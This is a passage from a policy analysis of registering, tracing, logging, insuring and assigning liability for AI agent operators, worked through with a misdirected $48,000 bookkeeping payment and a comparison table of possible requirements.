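The hard part is deciding how much evidence a victim needs for a registry lookup. A hotel with signed records of 2,000 fake bookings should qualify, but a shop that dislikes a customer's price-comparison agent should not. If every request had to go to court, small victims would often give up. A registry official could decide clear cases within a few days and send the rest to a judge. The registry should also log every lookup, since its staff could misuse their access.

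Flanagan points out that a service can verify that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. So the other party in an ordinary transaction often won't need the operator's name.

### Which logs to keep, where and for how long

For the bookkeeping firm, a useful log would contain what an investigator needs to reconstruct a payment, including every input to the model. Storing these logs would cost little. If the firm handled 400 invoices a month and each took up 1.2 megabytes (an invented figure), three years of logs would total about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

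The registry shouldn't hold any of this. Bengio and colleagues note that logs can contain sensitive information and become targets, so a central collection of every firm's invoices would attract hackers. The firm could keep the log and send the registry one 32-byte hash of it a day, so that later changes to the log could be detected. Three years of hashes would take up about 35 kilobytes and wouldn't reveal any client's business.

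Three years seems a reasonable time to keep payment agents' logs, because US businesses generally already have to keep invoices for about that long for tax purposes. The same rule would be much more intrusive for a household agent that reads medical emails. That agent's user could hold the log and choose when to delete it, except after an incident.

The rule also needs a consequence for missing logs. If a firm was required to keep a log and can't produce it, a court could presume that the log would have helped the other side. If the only penalty were a fine, a firm might choose to pay it rather than hand over a damaging log.

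### Insurance and someone to phone

Hadfield and colleagues don't include insurance or a staffed contact among the components they want as standard in an agent's profile, although either could help the bookkeeping client more than a better identifier would.

A bank that doubts the $48,000 payment needs to reach someone who can check it before the money leaves. Staffing a phone around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which at $30 an hour costs about $262,000 a year, more than any small bookkeeping firm could afford. A thousand firms sharing a service would each pay about $262 a year, but the service could only pause an agent and wake the owner. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, already requires companies that sell domain names to staff an abuse line for the police day and night and to review well-founded reports within 24 hours. A simpler rule for payment agents could have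 the bank hold any payment it has good reason to doubt until the firm answers during working hours.

Insurance matters when the firm is liable but has only $15,000. A sensible minimum level of cover would depend on how much the agent can lose. If the firm had $250,000 of cover, the bank could limit the agent to $250,000 a day across all its clients. If the agent started sending $48,000 from each of 40 accounts to the same fraudster, it could make only five payments on the first day. A firm that wanted a higher limit would have to buy more cover.

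Compulsory insurance gives insurers some control over who can operate an agent. Insurers might demand useful precautions, such as phoning suppliers, or refuse to cover small firms because insurers have too little data to set a price. A registry could limit this control by accepting a deposit instead of insurance, or by exempting agents whose daily limit is very low.

### Registering in advance

The best argument for advance registration is that an investigator can't create an ID after the harm. OpenAI and Hugging Face found each other through stolen credentials that both happened to recognise. Other victims may not be so lucky, and money is easiest to recover in the first day or so. A registry would give even a victim without lawyers or technical staff somewhere to start. It would also give banks a common system to check, which no bank could easily create alone.

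Registration would often work as intended for the careless operators who make up much of the problem. The usual objection is that criminals won't register, but if banks refuse large payments from unregistered agents, a criminal has to register, hijack somebody else's agent, or pay another way. Hadfield and colleagues warn that very strict limits could push agents into less regulated systems, including cryptocurrency.

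### Tracing only on authorised request

Most agents will never harm anyone, so a registry collects many names to find a few. Supporters of tracing on request would leave those names with the banks, hosting companies and model vendors that already have them, and let investigators ask for them only after something goes wrong. This would avoid creating a new central database that could be stolen. Investigators could also trace operators who never registered, for example by asking vendors to search for marked messages.

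The choice between the two depends partly on how often harm occurs. Let $k$ be the yearly cost of registering an operator, $p$ the chance that its agent causes harm that someone must trace that year, $c$ the cost of tracing it without a registry, and $d$ the extra loss caused by the delay. If a lookup costs almost nothing and finds the right operator, registration is cheaper when

$$k < p\,(c+d)$$

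Suppose registration costs $50 per operator each year, tracing an unregistered operator costs $20,000, and the delay costs the victim $10,000. Registration is then worthwhile if more than about one operator in 600 needs tracing each year. Operators whose agents pay bills or phone strangers might well exceed that rate, while those whose agents summarise newsletters surely won't. The formula leaves out the privacy of the other 599 operators, which is the main concern of people who prefer tracing on request.

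Tracing on request also depends on records that nobody has promised to keep. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, or the operator runs the model at home, a valid court order may produce nothing. Anyone who prefers this approach should therefore accept some duty to retain records.

### Relying mainly on liability

In the bookkeeping case, a phone call to the supplier would probably have saved the money. Identity wasn't the problem, and no ID scheme requires such a call. If the firm has to pay when its agent does worse than a competent clerk, it has a reason to find the cheapest precaution that works, even if no legislator has thought of it.

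Supporters of liability can add that governments would be writing detailed rules for technology whose standards are still changing, and that banks and insurers will demand IDs where they are useful, even if no law requires it. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS, the system for secure website connections, became the norm without central enforcement, after browsers, search engines and others pushed for it. American Express already plans to make registration a condition of its protection for agent purchases. A detailed identity rule could also weaken deterrence if courts treated compliance as proof of reasonable care.

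However, liability helps only if the victim can name a defendant who can pay. Even strict liability is no use when nobody can find the operator. Liability therefore works better for the bookkeeping client than for the hotel with the fake bookings.

Advance registration seems worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact large numbers of strangers, since banks and phone companies already have to identify many of their customers. Tracing on request is probably enough for most other agents. Liability has to apply in both cases, and complying with the identity rule shouldn't be a defence.

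### Privacy, surveillance, gatekeeping and small developers

Flanagan mainly worries that services will combine what they learn about people from their agents. Someone might use an agent to find affordable housing, manage a medical condition, or look for new work without a current client finding out. A website that sees the agent's instructions may learn the person's constraints and intentions as well as which pages they visited. If the agent carries the same ID everywhere, several websites could combine their records into a full profile of that person.

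The workshop's answer is the "pairwise" identifier. In existing login systems, this means showing a different identifier to each service, so services can't match their records by ID. This helps a lot, but Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could still identify its user. Pairwise identifiers also make it harder to recognise a bad agent. If ten websites each see a different ID, only the registry can tell that the complaints concern the same agent. The registry would need to link complaints without telling the websites anything else.

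Government surveillance is harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues mention that an overreaching government might force a company to reveal who is using an agent. A registry could split its records, with one organisation linking agent IDs to account numbers and another linking account numbers to names. Neither could identify a user alone, and a hacker would have to break into both. A government with power over both organisations could still compel them to hand over their records, so splitting them protects people best where courts are independent. Individuals are safest if the registry collects nothing about low-risk uses.

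Registration also gives power to whoever can refuse it. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models. Shops could use agent IDs to block such agents and claim security as the reason. Amazon has already won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent. To limit this power, a law could allow several competing registries, require written reasons for refusal, and provide a quick appeal. It could also bar large platforms from accepting only their own registry's IDs. These measures wouldn't require a shop to serve every agent; whether shops should have to is a question for competition law.

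Small developers fear that they will have to pay for compliance designed for large companies. People who run agents on their own computers also have no hosting company to handle the ID for them. Chan and colleagues warn that these users could be locked out of services, and suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which automated getting a website's security certificate.

Let's Encrypt's approach works well for issuing keys but doesn't provide a reliable name, because it checks only that the applicant controls a web domain, and a fraudster can control one too. Checking a legal identity costs more, and making the check very cheap would probably make it easier to fool. For agents that make payments, the developer's bank already checked the developer's identity when it opened the account, so it could vouch for the agent without charging for a second check. A student whose agent only reads public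 websites shouldn't need to register.

### Which requirements would have changed the outcome

The table applies the possible requirements to the four ways the $48,000 could have been misdirected. A requirement changes the outcome if it stops the payment or gets the client compensated. Requiring the operator's name would not change the outcome here because the client already knew its bookkeeper, but it could be decisive for a stranger harmed by a careless or malicious operator.

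| Requirement | The agent errs by itself | The agent is misled | A thief copies the key | The firm is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's name in a registry | No | No | No, it leads to the firm instead of the thief | No |
| Signature on every order | No | No | No, the copied key signs equally well | No |
| Key or credential tied to the firm's machine | No | No | Yes, unless the thief takes over the machine | No |
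| Client's approval of the payee's account | Only if the approval also names the invoice | Yes, if the account number comes from older records | Yes | Yes, unless the client had approved the accomplice |
| Full log, with hashes held outside the firm | Possibly, by helping to prove the mix-up | Possibly, by showing what the agent read | Rarely, though it may clear the agent | Possibly, if it records the staff's instructions |
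| Contact the bank can phone before paying | Yes, if the bank asks and the firm checks | Yes, if the bank asks and the firm phones the supplier | Yes, if the bank asks | No, the firm would confirm the order |
| Power to suspend the agent ID | Only for later payments | Only for later payments | Only for later payments | Only for later payments |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if the firm is liable | Yes, if the firm is liable | Only if the firm is liable, for instance for guarding the key carelessly | Probably not, since policies usually exclude the insured's own fraud |
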